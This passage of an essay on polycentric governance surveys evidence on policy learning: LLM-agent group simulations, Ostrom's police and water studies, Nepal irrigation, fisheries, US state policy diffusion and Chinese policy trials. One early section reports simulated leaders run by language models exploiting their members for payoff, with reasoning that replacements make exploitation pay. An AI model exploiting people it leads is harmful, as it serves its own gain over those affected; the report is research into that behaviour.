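The model identifies which group sizes could work but does not predict that anyone will form them, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran simulations in which GPT-6 Luna, a smaller language model, controlled 30 agents. They instructed each agent to maximize its own total payoff and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. After each five-round term, exploited members had to leave. Leaders could resign, other members could leave, and free agents could volunteer to lead, with one volunteer chosen at random. Agents without a group then chose whether to join one.

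The researchers ran five pairs of 20-term simulations, using the same random draws for both simulations in a pair. All 30 agents began under a single leader in one simulation and alone in the other.

| | One leader at the start | Agents alone at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Time that agents spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
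| Members' rounds under exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from joining | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary members' share | −4.4% | 8.1% |

By the researchers' definition, the agents formed a polycentric arrangement in 117 of 200 terms, and every simulation produced one at some point. The definition is lenient because it requires two groups of suitable size but not honest leaders. Agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of that size. Some groups grew to 14 members, lost the members they had exploited and then grew again. The agents responded to each result without settling on anything better, like the students who kept putting too much into the common pool.

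Leaders took most of what the groups saved by sharing costs. When everyone started under one leader, ordinary members collectively ended up worse off than if they had stayed alone. Members did better on all of these measures when everyone started alone, which suggests that an initial concentration of power can have lasting effects. There were only five pairs, so the researchers present the difference as descriptive.

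### When members are easy to replace

The model predicted that leaders of groups with 3 to 7 members would not exploit anyone. Luna nevertheless began new exploitation in about 21 percent of decisions in groups of that size, compared with 28 percent in larger groups. The difference was in the expected direction, but the threat of departure deterred exploitation much less than the theory assumed.

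The main reason is probably that in the theory a departed member's place stays empty for good, while leaders in the simulations could find replacements. If a leader of seven fills the place after one five-round term, the leader's loss from the departure drops from 2.26 to about 0.11, far below the 1.96 gained from exploitation. By the same calculation, only a group of two would be safe from exploitation, and nobody gains by joining a group that small. If a new member arrives immediately, the leader loses nothing.

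The matched comparison with GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, supports this explanation. The researchers showed Sol the situations that Luna's agents had faced, with the same information and options, and recorded what Sol would have done. These answers did not affect the simulations. Both models almost always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5 percent of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2 percent. In 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol chose to begin new exploitation 41.8 percent of the time and Luna 31.8 percent. A model's willingness to lead was therefore of almost no use in predicting how it would treat its members.

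In 440 of those cases, Sol exploited someone and Luna did not. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the models' written explanations into four themes. The future cost of losing members made up 67 percent of the content of Luna's explanations and 3 percent of Sol's, while turnover and the prospect of maintaining group size made up 15 percent of Luna's and 65 percent of Sol's. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, but the reasons fit the arithmetic. When replacements come quickly, a leader profits more by following Sol's reasoning.

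Replacements may have come quickly because only the leader and the victim knew about exploitation. An agent choosing a group could see how many members it had but not how the leader had treated them. A member who left also had an even chance, at each later choice of group, of regaining the option to return. In Gürerk's experiment, by contrast, everyone saw how members of both communities had fared. Publishing each leader's record might have made departures more damaging to leaders by warning off the next recruits, but the simulations did not include that condition.

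### Many centers and different behavior

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, in which authority is spread over several centers, from behavioral diversity, in which the centers make different decisions in comparable situations. Six groups with six leaders are structurally polycentric, but a member gains little by switching groups if all six leaders would exploit the same kind of member at the same moment.

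The distinction matters for both joint failure and learning, because leaders who all choose the same policy make the same mistakes and have no other policy to compare it with.

Luna and Sol disagreed about whether to exploit in roughly a third of cases, so changing the model can change how a leader behaves. The comparison does not show whether several leaders controlled by the same model make the same mistakes together. To test this, researchers would have to measure how closely those leaders' decisions match and compare the result with that for leaders controlled by different models. Mixing Luna and Sol would vary the leaders' conduct, but members would still need a way to discover which leaders treated people better.

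### What the experimenters supplied

In all of these experiments, each participant belonged to one group at a time. An exploited agent could leave, but it could not stay and appeal to a second center with authority over the same leader. The experiments therefore lacked overlapping jurisdiction, which Vincent Ostrom relied on to check a political boss. Their results are better evidence about competition between separate groups than about the situation of a resident who lives under a city, a county and a water district at once.

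The experimenters also acted as a central authority that nobody could disobey. Their software counted tokens correctly, collected every fine and kept players from changing the game. Real governments have to maintain shared rules against powerful members, and officials may falsify the results that others want to study. These designs remove both problems, so they cannot show how well a polycentric order would handle them.

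The design of a simulation can also predetermine its result. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) reports that a simulated planner outperformed simulated markets in all 15 test economies. He notes that the planner, unlike the firms, could use a table of what each industry needed from the others, and that about 41 percent of sectors in a typical test economy had no firms. Despite the paper's title, the simulation does not yet include a polycentric alternative.

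Some evidence suggests that behavior in such games carries over to life outside them. Ostrom cites a study of fishers on a Brazilian lake in which those who contributed more in an experiment also used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape. This supports using games to study cooperation, but not to study how governments discover better rules. None of these experiments included one group working out a rule for a problem it did not understand and another group then copying it. Testing that would require hiding how the resource works, letting groups write their own rules, placing some people under two groups at once, and making each group decide whether to pay for evidence about the others.

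## Field comparisons of police, water and fisheries

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the best possible outcome in advance, so researchers compare similar places under different governments. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues began comparing police departments this way in 1970. Reformers wanted to merge small suburban forces into large professional ones, and some proposals would have cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 percent. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976) pointed out in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* that reformers had made their main recommendations without citing evidence that mergers would help.

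### Matched neighborhoods

The first study compared Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence, three small cities on the edge of Indianapolis, with three adjacent neighborhoods that had similar houses and incomes but that the Indianapolis police patrolled. Each city had 12,000 to 16,000 residents and between 18 and 25 police officers, while the Indianapolis force had more than 1,100 officers. All six areas were white and middle-class. The researchers asked residents what crimes they had suffered, what the police had done about them and how good they thought the service was.

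Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (1977) found in *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* that the large department did no better than the small ones on any measure. People in the neighborhoods it served reported more crime against them, less help from the police, slower responses and less follow-up than people in the small cities. Costs were harder to compare. Indianapolis spent $21.33 per resident on police citywide, but the researchers estimated that only $10.72 per resident reached the three neighborhoods, against $12.76 in the small cities. By that estimate, the small cities had better service but spent about a fifth more per resident, and the researchers drew no conclusion about efficiency.

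Colleagues repeated the design in Grand Rapids and Nashville with much the same results. They also found that small and large departments stopped residents about equally often, so leniency does not explain why the small ones were more popular. In the Chicago area, the team compared two poor Black villages with three similar neighborhoods inside the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per resident on policing, but its residents reported no better experiences and gave somewhat lower ratings. The similar ratings may mean only that both groups had poor service.

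In 1972 the team moved to St. Louis and compared 44 neighborhoods. The table shows what share of the neighborhoods in each group did better than the mean.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer (9 neighborhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| Fewer residents who know someone the police mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |
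| More residents who say police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More residents who call the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| More residents who strongly agree that police treat everyone equally | 78% | 46% | 45% |

The large departments did badly on most of the ratings but scored best on mistreatment. The researchers counted a high rate of stopping residents as good performance, which is an odd choice because residents who were stopped often might have considered it bad. Medium-sized departments came out ahead on this measure.

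Elinor Ostrom and Parks also reanalyzed a national survey in a 1973 study and found no support for the belief that larger jurisdictions provide better policing. But when they counted the police jurisdictions in each metropolitan area, without adjusting for population, they found some support for the reformers' claims, particularly that having fewer jurisdictions goes with lower spending.

### Patrols and laboratories

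In 1974 and 1975, the team surveyed police agencies in 80 metropolitan areas to learn how dozens of departments in one region divided their work, which neighborhood surveys could not show. The 80 were drawn from the 200 areas that had fewer than 1.5 million people and did not cross a state line. The team found 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes, but only 83 crime laboratories, nearly half of them belonging to state agencies. Only 8 percent of the 1,454 did their own laboratory analysis, and 15 percent trained their own recruits. The others used a specialist or a larger force, much as Lakewood hired Los Angeles County.

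Departments with 10 or fewer officers could then assign almost 100 percent of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56 percent. Ostrom and colleagues also found little of the duplication that reformers complained of. Where two agencies served the same area, they usually divided the work. A town's police might patrol until midnight and the county sheriff after that, or the state police might take the freeway and the town police the other roads.

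More patrols do not necessarily mean less crime. In *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), the team warned readers not to conclude that small departments protect people better. Parks (1982), in *Metropolitan Service Delivery Structure and Police Performance*, made the trade-off clearer by comparing what more than 400 departments obtained for each $100,000 of salaries. These are the figures for the median department of each size:

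| Full-time officers | Crimes cleared by arrest in a year | Patrol units on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 30 | 19.0 | 1.56 |
| 31 to 75 | 37.0 | 1.04 |
| 76 to 150 | 54.8 | 0.95 |
| More than 150 | 58.9 | 0.73 |

For the same money, the smallest departments fielded about twice as many patrols as the largest and solved about a third as many crimes. Some of the difference in crimes solved must come from the amount of crime, since police in a quiet suburb have fewer crimes to solve. Even so, the table makes it hard to conclude that either small or large departments are better in general.

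Parks also made the program's most direct claim about learning. Police chiefs meet chiefs from neighboring departments at regional associations, and residents notice how other towns do things when they visit friends or drive through, so a chief should find it harder to hide waste. Consistent with this, the most efficient departments in areas with many police forces got more from each officer than the most efficient departments in areas with few.

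A larger group of departments could also have a better top performer by chance, without any learning. Suppose that one department in ten is excellent, regardless of where it is. A group of five then has a 41 percent chance of containing an excellent one, and a group of 20 has an 88 percent chance, so comparing only the best departments favors the larger group. Parks called his results preliminary because he had not yet controlled for local conditions. To show learning, he would have needed to see a department adopt a neighbor's method and then improve.

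### Objections to the police studies

Critics doubted that residents could judge the police. The political scientist Brian Stipak argued in 1979 that satisfaction with a city service may have little to do with its quality, because people differ in what they expect and often know little about what an agency does. This is a strong objection to asking residents whether the police do an outstanding job, but a weaker one to asking whether a burglar had broken into their home and whether an officer came. Whitaker and colleagues added that official records are not neutral either, because departments record crimes differently and may change their practice when they know that someone is using the figures to judge them. Members of the team later rode along on about 900 police shifts and interviewed some of the citizens whose encounters with the police they had watched. *Riding in Cars with Boys*, a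 defense of this fieldwork, treats it as Elinor Ostrom's most lasting contribution to the study of public services.

The choice of places is a more serious problem. Matching neighborhoods by income, age and housing does not account for the possibility that people moved to a small independent city because they liked how it was run. The small cities near Indianapolis also had a large police force nearby, so their low costs and good ratings are weak evidence of what would happen if the large force were broken up too.

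William Lyons and David Lowery tested the wider argument in 1989 by comparing matched neighborhoods in two Kentucky areas. Lexington had merged with its county, while the area around Louisville still had many small governments. Residents in the Louisville area were no better informed, no more involved and no more satisfied than those in Lexington. This counts against Parks's explanation, which depends on residents knowing roughly who provides their services and how well.

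None of these comparisons follows a department through a merger. Richard Boylan, an economist at Rice University, came closer by studying cities that closed their police departments and left policing to the county. According to the university's summary, *Rice U. research*, he compared 521 cities that did this between 1972 and 2019 with similar cities that kept their departments. Overall crime did not change, and police-related deaths fell. The study's abstract, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *A new take on “defund the police”* (2022), adds that higher spending by county sheriffs offset the cities' savings.

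Boylan found neither the savings that reformers had expected nor the decline in service that the police studies suggested. More important for learning, he also found that less information was available about crime in a city after it disbanded its department. Residents may therefore be unable to tell whether the change was a good idea, even if the county polices their town competently.

### Ferguson

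In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, a suburb of St. Louis with about 21,000 people, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager. The protests that followed drew attention to how St. Louis County was governed, with about 90 municipalities, most of which had their own courts. The United States Department of Justice investigated Ferguson and reported in 2015 that city officials had pressed the police and the court to raise money. Fines and court fees brought in $1.38 million of the city's $11.07 million in general revenue in 2010, about an eighth. In its 2015 budget, the city expected them to bring in $3.09 million of $13.26 million, nearly a quarter.

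Black residents made up 67 percent of Ferguson's population and received 90 percent of the citations. Missing a payment or a court date could lead to an arrest warrant, and by the end of 2014 more than 16,000 people had outstanding warrants from the city's court, many of whom lived elsewhere. Someone driving to work through several small towns could be fined in each without being able to vote in any of them. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors had described the same fault in 1961, with the example of a city that discharges its sewage on people downstream.

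Ferguson's police department had 54 officers, which would have put it in the middle group of the 1972 study, the group with the best ratings for speed and overall performance. The study could not have predicted what the department did 40 years later. But averaging a neighborhood's survey answers can hide a department's bad treatment of a minority if it serves most people well, and a survey that counts frequent stops as good work may even give such a department a higher score.

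The best-known reply from the Ostroms' defenders concerns American policing in general. In *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015) accept that later attempts at community policing, in which officers work closely with the residents of an area, mostly failed. They blame the federal government for drawing local police into its own priorities and helping to militarize them. Federal influence may explain the armored vehicles that appeared at the protests, but it does not explain the fines, which were a local policy that funded local government.

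A better defense is that other levels of government stepped in to correct Ferguson. Federal investigators exposed the practice, and in 2015 Missouri reduced the share of revenue that a municipality could keep from traffic fines, from 30 percent to 20 percent. The state also set a stricter limit for St. Louis County, but its supreme court later struck that limit down. Overlapping jurisdiction did lead to correction, but only after a death and weeks of protest. For years before that, the nearby towns could easily observe one another, yet many of them raised revenue in the same way.

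### West Basin

The best case for polycentric learning in the Ostroms' work is West Basin, a groundwater basin under the coast of Los Angeles County. In the 1940s, hundreds of users, including cities, water companies and oil refineries, pumped out more water than rain and streams put back. The water table fell below sea level, and salt water moved inland. Elinor Ostrom studied the users' response for her doctorate and returned to it in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990).

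The users could follow the example of the inland Raymond Basin, where Pasadena had sued its neighbors in 1937. The court asked a state agency to determine how much water the basin could yield each year. The agency found that it could yield 21,900 acre-feet, while its users were taking 29,400. (An acre-foot of water covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) Nearly all the parties then negotiated a settlement in which everyone cut back by the same proportion, and the judge adopted it in 1944.

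In 1945 three users of West Basin began a similar suit against about 500 others. They also formed an association that met regularly to share information. Elinor Ostrom remarked that the same people behaved quite differently in its monthly meetings, in the courtroom and before the legislature. The Raymond solution did not work there. In 1952 the state agency recommended cutting pumping to about 30,000 acre-feet a year, roughly a third of the current amount, and the users refused to cut that much. They worked out an interim agreement that would bind nobody until users with most of the water rights had signed, and it took effect in 1955. The final judgment, in 1961, allowed them about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice what the state had recommended.

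The users made up the remaining shortage in other ways. They had created a water district in 1947 to buy water from the Colorado River. In the early 1950s the county flood control district tested a row of wells at Manhattan Beach that forced fresh water into the ground to keep seawater out. The test worked, and the county later extended the barrier. In 1959 voters in West Basin and the neighboring Central Basin approved a replenishment district with the power to tax pumping and use the money to refill both basins. Orange County, to the south, already had a similar tax.

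Central Basin's users had watched all this, and some of them pumped from both basins. They did much of their negotiating before filing their own suit in 1962. They had an interim agreement within the year and a final judgment in 1965. The case took less than four years from lawsuit to judgment, compared with 16 in West Basin.

This case shows every step of learning. The basins tried different rules, and an official watermaster published what each user pumped. People judged the Raymond formula too severe for West Basin, changed it, and passed the improved procedure on to a neighbor. Orange County did not copy the others. It kept its tax on pumping and never had a court divide up its water, so the region tested two ways of controlling the same problem.

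The case is limited evidence for polycentric orders in general. A state court compelled everyone to take part, and a state agency did the measuring. Water from distant rivers softened the cuts, so the users never had to live within their own basin's supply. The method also failed in the Mojave Desert, where a water agency started a similar suit in the 1960s and abandoned it in 1976 after many users resisted.

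The Raymond formula also had the side effect of encouraging users elsewhere to pump more before anyone sued, because it gave people rights in proportion to what they had been pumping. Local users had spread the formula from basin to basin, but it took the California Supreme Court to correct this fault, by restricting the formula in 1975.

### Irrigation in Nepal

West Basin is a single region, and Elinor Ostrom wanted to know whether people who govern their own water generally do better. In Nepal, farmers built and run many irrigation systems, while government agencies run others. Wai Fung Lam compared more than 100 of these systems. Ostrom reported that farmers who diverted rivers with mud, rock, timber and sticks grew more crops a year, with higher yields, than those who depended on modern concrete and iron works run by a national agency. She also reported that farmer-run systems in Lam's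 data stayed in better repair and delivered more water to fields at the far end of the canal, and that these advantages remained after he allowed for environmental differences.

Researchers later expanded the data to 229 systems, and Neeraj Joshi and colleagues published the comparison in 2000. They rated 14 percent of the 181 farmer-run systems as in poor condition, compared with 46 percent of the 48 agency-run systems.

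In 1993, Elinor Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner offered an explanation for why better engineering would go with worse results. A dam of mud and sticks washes out every year, so farmers near the river need help from those downstream to rebuild it, and the downstream farmers can demand a fair share of the water in return. A concrete dam needs little repair, so the farmers near the river can take as much water as they like.

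The comparison is among the strongest in the field literature, but it may be biased toward farmer-run systems. Those that failed long ago have disappeared, while a ministry can keep a bad system going for decades. Agencies may also have taken on the more difficult sites, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. There is less evidence from other countries. Elinor Ostrom reported that in a set of 47 published cases, 18 of 25 farmer-run systems performed well. For the 12 agency-run systems, she reported that seven performed well, which is 58 percent, but gave the percentage as 40. With so few cases, the difference between farmer-run and agency-run systems could be due to chance whichever figure is correct.

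Most of this work measures each irrigation system once, but Lam and Ostrom followed 19 systems for more than a decade after a project that began in 1985. The project had paid for better canals and for farmers to visit well-run systems elsewhere to see how they were organized. The better canals helped almost everywhere at first, but the gains lasted mainly where farmers had leaders, rules and a habit of doing maintenance together. Their study is much better evidence about learning than the larger comparison, because it shows what farmers did after seeing another group's rules.

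### Lobster in Maine and salmon in Washington

Fisheries in Maine and Washington combine local and central control, which is closer to what the Ostroms meant by a polycentric order than either kind of control alone.

In Maine, the lobster fishers of each harbor form a "harbor gang", which controls a stretch of coast and decides who may fish there. Outsiders who set traps there may find them destroyed. The state bars everyone from keeping lobsters that are too small or too large, females carrying eggs, and females with a V-shaped notch in the tail, which marks them as having carried eggs before. Ostrom described how the gangs and the state have supported each other since the 1920s, when stocks were very low and many fishers ignored the rules. The state threatened to close the fishery, local enforcement improved, and by the late 1930s stocks had recovered.

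In the 1990s, when changes in the fishery were weakening the harbor gangs, the state divided the coast into zones and let fishers elect a council for each. The councils could limit traps and fishing times. They soon formed a joint council to handle problems that crossed zones, though nobody had ordered them to. At the time, about six state patrol officers were enough to police 6,800 lobster fishers along with the other fisheries.

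Elinor Ostrom treated Maine's growing lobster catches as evidence of good government, but the water was also warming, and there were far fewer cod to eat young lobsters. Arnault Le Bris and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a 2018 study, which estimated that lobster numbers in the Gulf of Maine rose by 515 percent between 1985 and 2014, and would have risen by 242 percent without measures such as protecting notched females. Southern New England had weaker protections, and its lobster population collapsed as the water warmed. So the rules mattered, though perhaps half of the increase would have happened without them. Southern New England could have copied Maine's rules decades earlier but did not do so in time.

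In 1974 a federal judge ruled that Washington tribes with nineteenth-century treaties had a right to half of the fish that passed through their usual fishing areas. The state then had to manage its salmon together with 21 tribes. According to Ostrom, state and federal agencies had previously managed salmon in large groups of species and had spent little time on the rivers where they breed, while the tribes concentrated on particular stocks. State involvement made it safe for each group to conserve fish, because each group knew that the others were bound to do the same.

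She judged that this worked much better than the old system. Management may have improved, but the fish have not recovered. In 1999 the federal government listed Puget Sound's Chinook salmon as threatened, and they are still on the list. The arrangement has been valuable in a different way, because it helped the tribes, a weaker center of decision, make the state correct a mistake. The tribes sued the state over culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads, because many of them blocked salmon from reaching their breeding grounds. The case took 17 years and ended in 2018, when an evenly divided Supreme Court left in place the order to replace the culverts.

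### Evidence from more than one date

The police studies and the work in Nepal mostly record performance in a particular year. West Basin and Maine have the long histories that a study of learning needs, but Elinor Ostrom presented both as successes, and neither has a matching case in which a single authority faced the same problem. In *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2024), Elizabeth Baldwin, Andreas Thiel and colleagues call for long-term research on polycentric systems and offer a framework for tracing how the results of one period affect decisions in the next.

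An earlier review concerned groups that manage their own resources. Elinor Ostrom had listed features that long-lasting groups tended to share, such as clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. Michael Cox and two colleagues checked her list against about 100 studies. About two-thirds of the studies supported the idea that lasting systems had most of these features and failed ones did not. This finding is useful to anyone designing a fishery, but survival is a poor measure of learning. A group can keep the same rules for a century because they work, because nobody dares to change them, or because nothing around it has changed.

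Forest research offers a better method. In 1992 Elinor Ostrom's group began building a network of research centers that use the same methods in many countries to measure forests and interview their users, and that return to the sites later. One early analysis of 163 forests found no difference in density between official protected areas and other forests. Another, of 178 groups of users, found that forests were denser where users did more monitoring. Researchers cannot tell from a single visit whether monitoring protected the trees or whether people monitor more when a forest is worth guarding. Repeat visits allow them to check whether the monitoring or the dense forest came first.

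## Whether states and provinces work as policy laboratories

American states are a good place to test Louis Brandeis's claim that a state can "serve as a laboratory". Legislatures date every law they pass, so anyone can reconstruct the order in which states adopted a policy.

The best-known defense of state policy experiments comes from Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and a newcomer had to show that the existing supply was inadequate. Ernest Liebmann had no license, and Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts that he challenged the law as an arbitrary interference with his liberty. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him and barred Oklahoma from enforcing the law. In his dissent, quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, Brandeis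 argued that governments should have the power "to remould, through experimentation" their economic institutions.

Brandeis was asking judges to let states try new policies. In his famous sentence about states as laboratories, he did not predict that other states would study the results or copy what worked.

### Children's health insurance

Congress created the State Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997. According to the Cato Institute (2007), the federal government gave states grants to provide coverage it defined, and by 2006 the program covered 7.4 million people at a cost of about $8 billion. States still set many of the terms, such as how much families paid, so they could try different versions of the same program.

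Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied policy changes that states made between 1998 and 2001. He compared states in ordered pairs for each year, so Ohio copying Indiana counted separately from Indiana copying Ohio. This let him test whether one state's policy moved toward another's, and whether that depended on how well the other state's policy had worked. He found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful policies than failing ones.

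This is close to what learning should look like, because the copying depended on results. Shared budget pressure alone would not explain why states moved toward the successful programs, though it might lead two states to make the same change independently.

Volden also found that evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for changes that raised them. States may therefore have learned to run the program cheaply more readily than to improve it at greater expense. Evidence of success also mattered more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did, which is surprising if one expects experts to follow evidence more closely than politicians do.

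### Seventy years of state laws

One program over four years is a small sample. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 policies that the 48 contiguous states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from abortion and guns to wills. Most came from a database built by political scientists, and 53 came from economics papers that estimated a policy's effects.

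Many policies spread to only a few states. Of 167 policies that first appeared in the 1980s or 1990s and that the economists could follow for ten years, 90 had ten or fewer adopters after ten years, and only 22 had more than 30. Richer and more populous states were no more likely than others to adopt a policy first, but more urban states were.

To see what predicts adoption, the economists took each state that did not yet have a policy and looked at which states already did. If 16 states have adopted it and five of them are among the 15 nearest to the state without it, that is about what chance would produce, and the measure of clustering is close to zero. If ten of them are among the nearest 15, that is very unlikely to happen by chance, and the measure is close to one. The economists built comparable measures for states with similar populations and economies, similar Republican shares of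 the presidential vote, and the same party in control of the state government.

The table gives their estimates of how strongly each kind of clustering predicts adoption. The last column converts the 2010s estimates into a state's yearly chance of adopting a policy when the measure is one, assuming that chance is 5 percent when the measure is zero.

| States alike in | Earlier estimate | 2010s estimate | Yearly chance of adoption |
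|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 | 7.4% |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 | 6.0% |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 | 7.8% |
| Party in full control of state government | No consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 | 9.1% |

Neighbors matter about as much as they did fifty years ago, but since 2000 party has mattered more.

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, illustrates the change. When it began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. Starting in 2014, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering newly eligible adults, and later 90 percent. This time the Republican share of the vote predicted very accurately when a state would accept, and many Republican states refused, even though a larger share of their people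 stood to gain coverage. DellaVigna and Kim see this as a poor match between policy and need. Voters who oppose public insurance on principle might disagree, and results from other states would not necessarily change their minds.

### Why one state copies another

States can adopt the same law for different reasons. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) separates learning from competition and imitation. A state learns if it adopts a neighbor's tax credit because the credit created jobs there. It competes if it adopts the credit to stop employers from moving across the border, and it imitates if it only wants to resemble a state it admires. The Center's examples of imitation within a party include voter identification laws in Republican states and gun regulation in Democratic ones. Two states may also respond to a common pressure, such as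 a recession or the same lobbyist, without either copying the other.

Clustering among neighbors fits all of these explanations, and DellaVigna and Kim acknowledge that they cannot tell the explanations apart for the earlier decades. But researchers can test them in other ways. If neighboring states pass the same laws because their voters want the same things, surveys of voters should account for much of the clustering. Migration between two states roughly indicates how much information flows between them and how much they compete.

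The economists added both measures for 33 states with enough survey data. The estimates for location and for population and economy fell by more than a third. For 2000 to 2020, the estimate for vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the estimate for party control fell only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. The growing influence of party control therefore does not seem to come from voters' opinions or from contact between the states.

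A second test covers states where one party gained control of the governorship and both legislative chambers. When this happened between 1990 and 2020, the state's yearly chance of adopting a policy aligned with the new governing party rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies aligned with the other party. This is a large effect, since the normal yearly chance is around 5 percent. Neutral policies spread no faster. The same change of control had no partisan effect between 1950 and 1989.

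None of this directly shows whether states were copying successes, because most of the 602 policies have no common measure of success. DellaVigna and Kim could classify some of the 53 policies from economics papers as effective or ineffective, and they found that party now plays a large part in the spread of both. A legislature may still learn from states its own party governs, but it ignores trials elsewhere that might have shown its favorite policy to be a mistake.

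### The networks behind the laws

DellaVigna and Kim leave open what gives parties this influence, but they mention lobbyists, party rules and organizations such as the American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies legislators with ready-made bills. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, treat such organizations as the main actors. They argue that the usual account never explains how states overcome a shortage of resources, misaligned incentives and the temptation to let other states do the experimenting. In their account, coordinated networks of interest groups, activists and funders often supply what the states lack.

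Networks that work across many states are a plausible answer to the free-riding problem. A network active in twenty states can use a trial's results in all of them, so it has more reason to pay for drafting and defending a law.

The networks cannot pass laws themselves, however. Tyler and Gerken's account still depends on separate state legislatures that can adopt a policy Congress or a neighboring state has rejected. The states may not invent most of what they enact, but they make it possible to compare places that have a policy with places that don't.

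The number of states that adopt a law can overstate how much experimenting goes on. If a network persuades twenty states to pass the same bill, they have tested only one design. Networks also have a reason to advertise results that favor their cause. Tyler and Gerken want courts to set ground rules for competition between networks instead of trying to protect state autonomy. Such rules might keep rival networks competing, but they would not by themselves give anyone a reason to publish a disappointing result.

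### Trials arranged from Beijing

A central government could avoid some of these problems by ordering trials in different places and comparing them. Cai and Treisman's model showed why this might work, but they assumed that the center would see the true results. China's government has run such trials for decades, and its record offers a test of that assumption. A ministry announces a policy, designates some provinces, cities or counties as "experimentation points" or invites volunteers, and often adds more places in later waves. It then decides whether to extend the policy nationwide.

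Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 54 percent became national policy. The commission that guides many of the experiments had said that test sites "should be fairly representative", because the purpose was to learn about the whole country. Wang and Yang compared income per person in the test sites and in places left out, in the year before each experiment. The sites were richer in 80.7 percent of the experiments, and in about half of all experiments the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

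Trials that involved several ministries were slightly less skewed toward rich places than simple ones, so the skew does not seem to come from a reasonable wish to start complicated policies where officials are most competent. The skew was also larger when ministries had set no timetable for national adoption in advance, and so presumably had more to learn, which means they were not saving the rich places for policies they had already decided to adopt.

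Officials' careers also help explain why experiments were biased toward rich places. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. When a minister took office, a province where he had once worked received 28.8 percent more of that ministry's experiments. Wang and Yang estimate that such conflicts of interest account for nearly half of the bias.

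Local officials worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant field by about 5 percent, but other counties did not increase their spending when the policy became national. A trial of a new way to run rural schools would therefore measure the combined effect of the reform and extra money that most schools would never get.

The central government could still have learned much from the trials if it had allowed for these differences. To check whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at windfalls from land sales. Counties with land suitable for building earned more when interest rates favored developers, regardless of the merits of the policy they were testing. Yet when a test county's land revenue doubled, the policy's chance of becoming national rose by 2.9 percentage points. When a new local leader with markedly better career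 prospects took over during a trial, the chance rose by 7.1 points. The central government apparently mistook the results of extra money and effort for evidence that the policy worked.

National results were therefore much weaker. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth shrank by 74 percent once it spread beyond the test sites, so a policy that added one percentage point to growth in the trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. The places that gained the most were similar in wealth to the test sites, so biased trials probably helped richer regions at the expense of poorer ones. The version of the study published in 2025 keeps the main conclusions that the choice of test sites was skewed, the effort put into the trials could not be repeated, and the central government trusted the results too much.

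One experiment that went better began in 2003, when the government tried letting provinces deal directly with counties on finances, bypassing the cities in between. The first counties were much richer than average, but by 2007 the government had shifted toward choosing poor ones. Wang and Yang found that the change helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones, and projected that extending it nationwide would have had an effect of about zero. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it. The evidence may not have changed anyone's mind, but if the government had stopped after the first two years, it would have seen results mostly from counties that gained.

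Wang and Yang acknowledge that their findings do not show China would have done better without trials. The government did not extend 46 percent of its experiments, and so avoided at least some bad national policies. The trials may also have had purposes other than learning. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024) treats some trials partly as a way to persuade citizens that a controversial policy is right. If so, it makes sense to hold them where the policy will look good.

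By contrast, early adopters among the American states are not especially rich, so their results may be a better guide to what would happen elsewhere, but usually nobody has arranged the trials so that others can compare them.

### Local invention under one center

Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 Chinese policies through 3.7 million documents and found that local governments had introduced 82 percent of them. About a quarter of these local policies later became national policies or centrally led trials, and nearly a third never spread beyond where they began. Some important reforms started without permission. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* describes farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials who ignored Beijing's prohibitions, and cites the land reform of the late 1970s as a prominent example of change from below.

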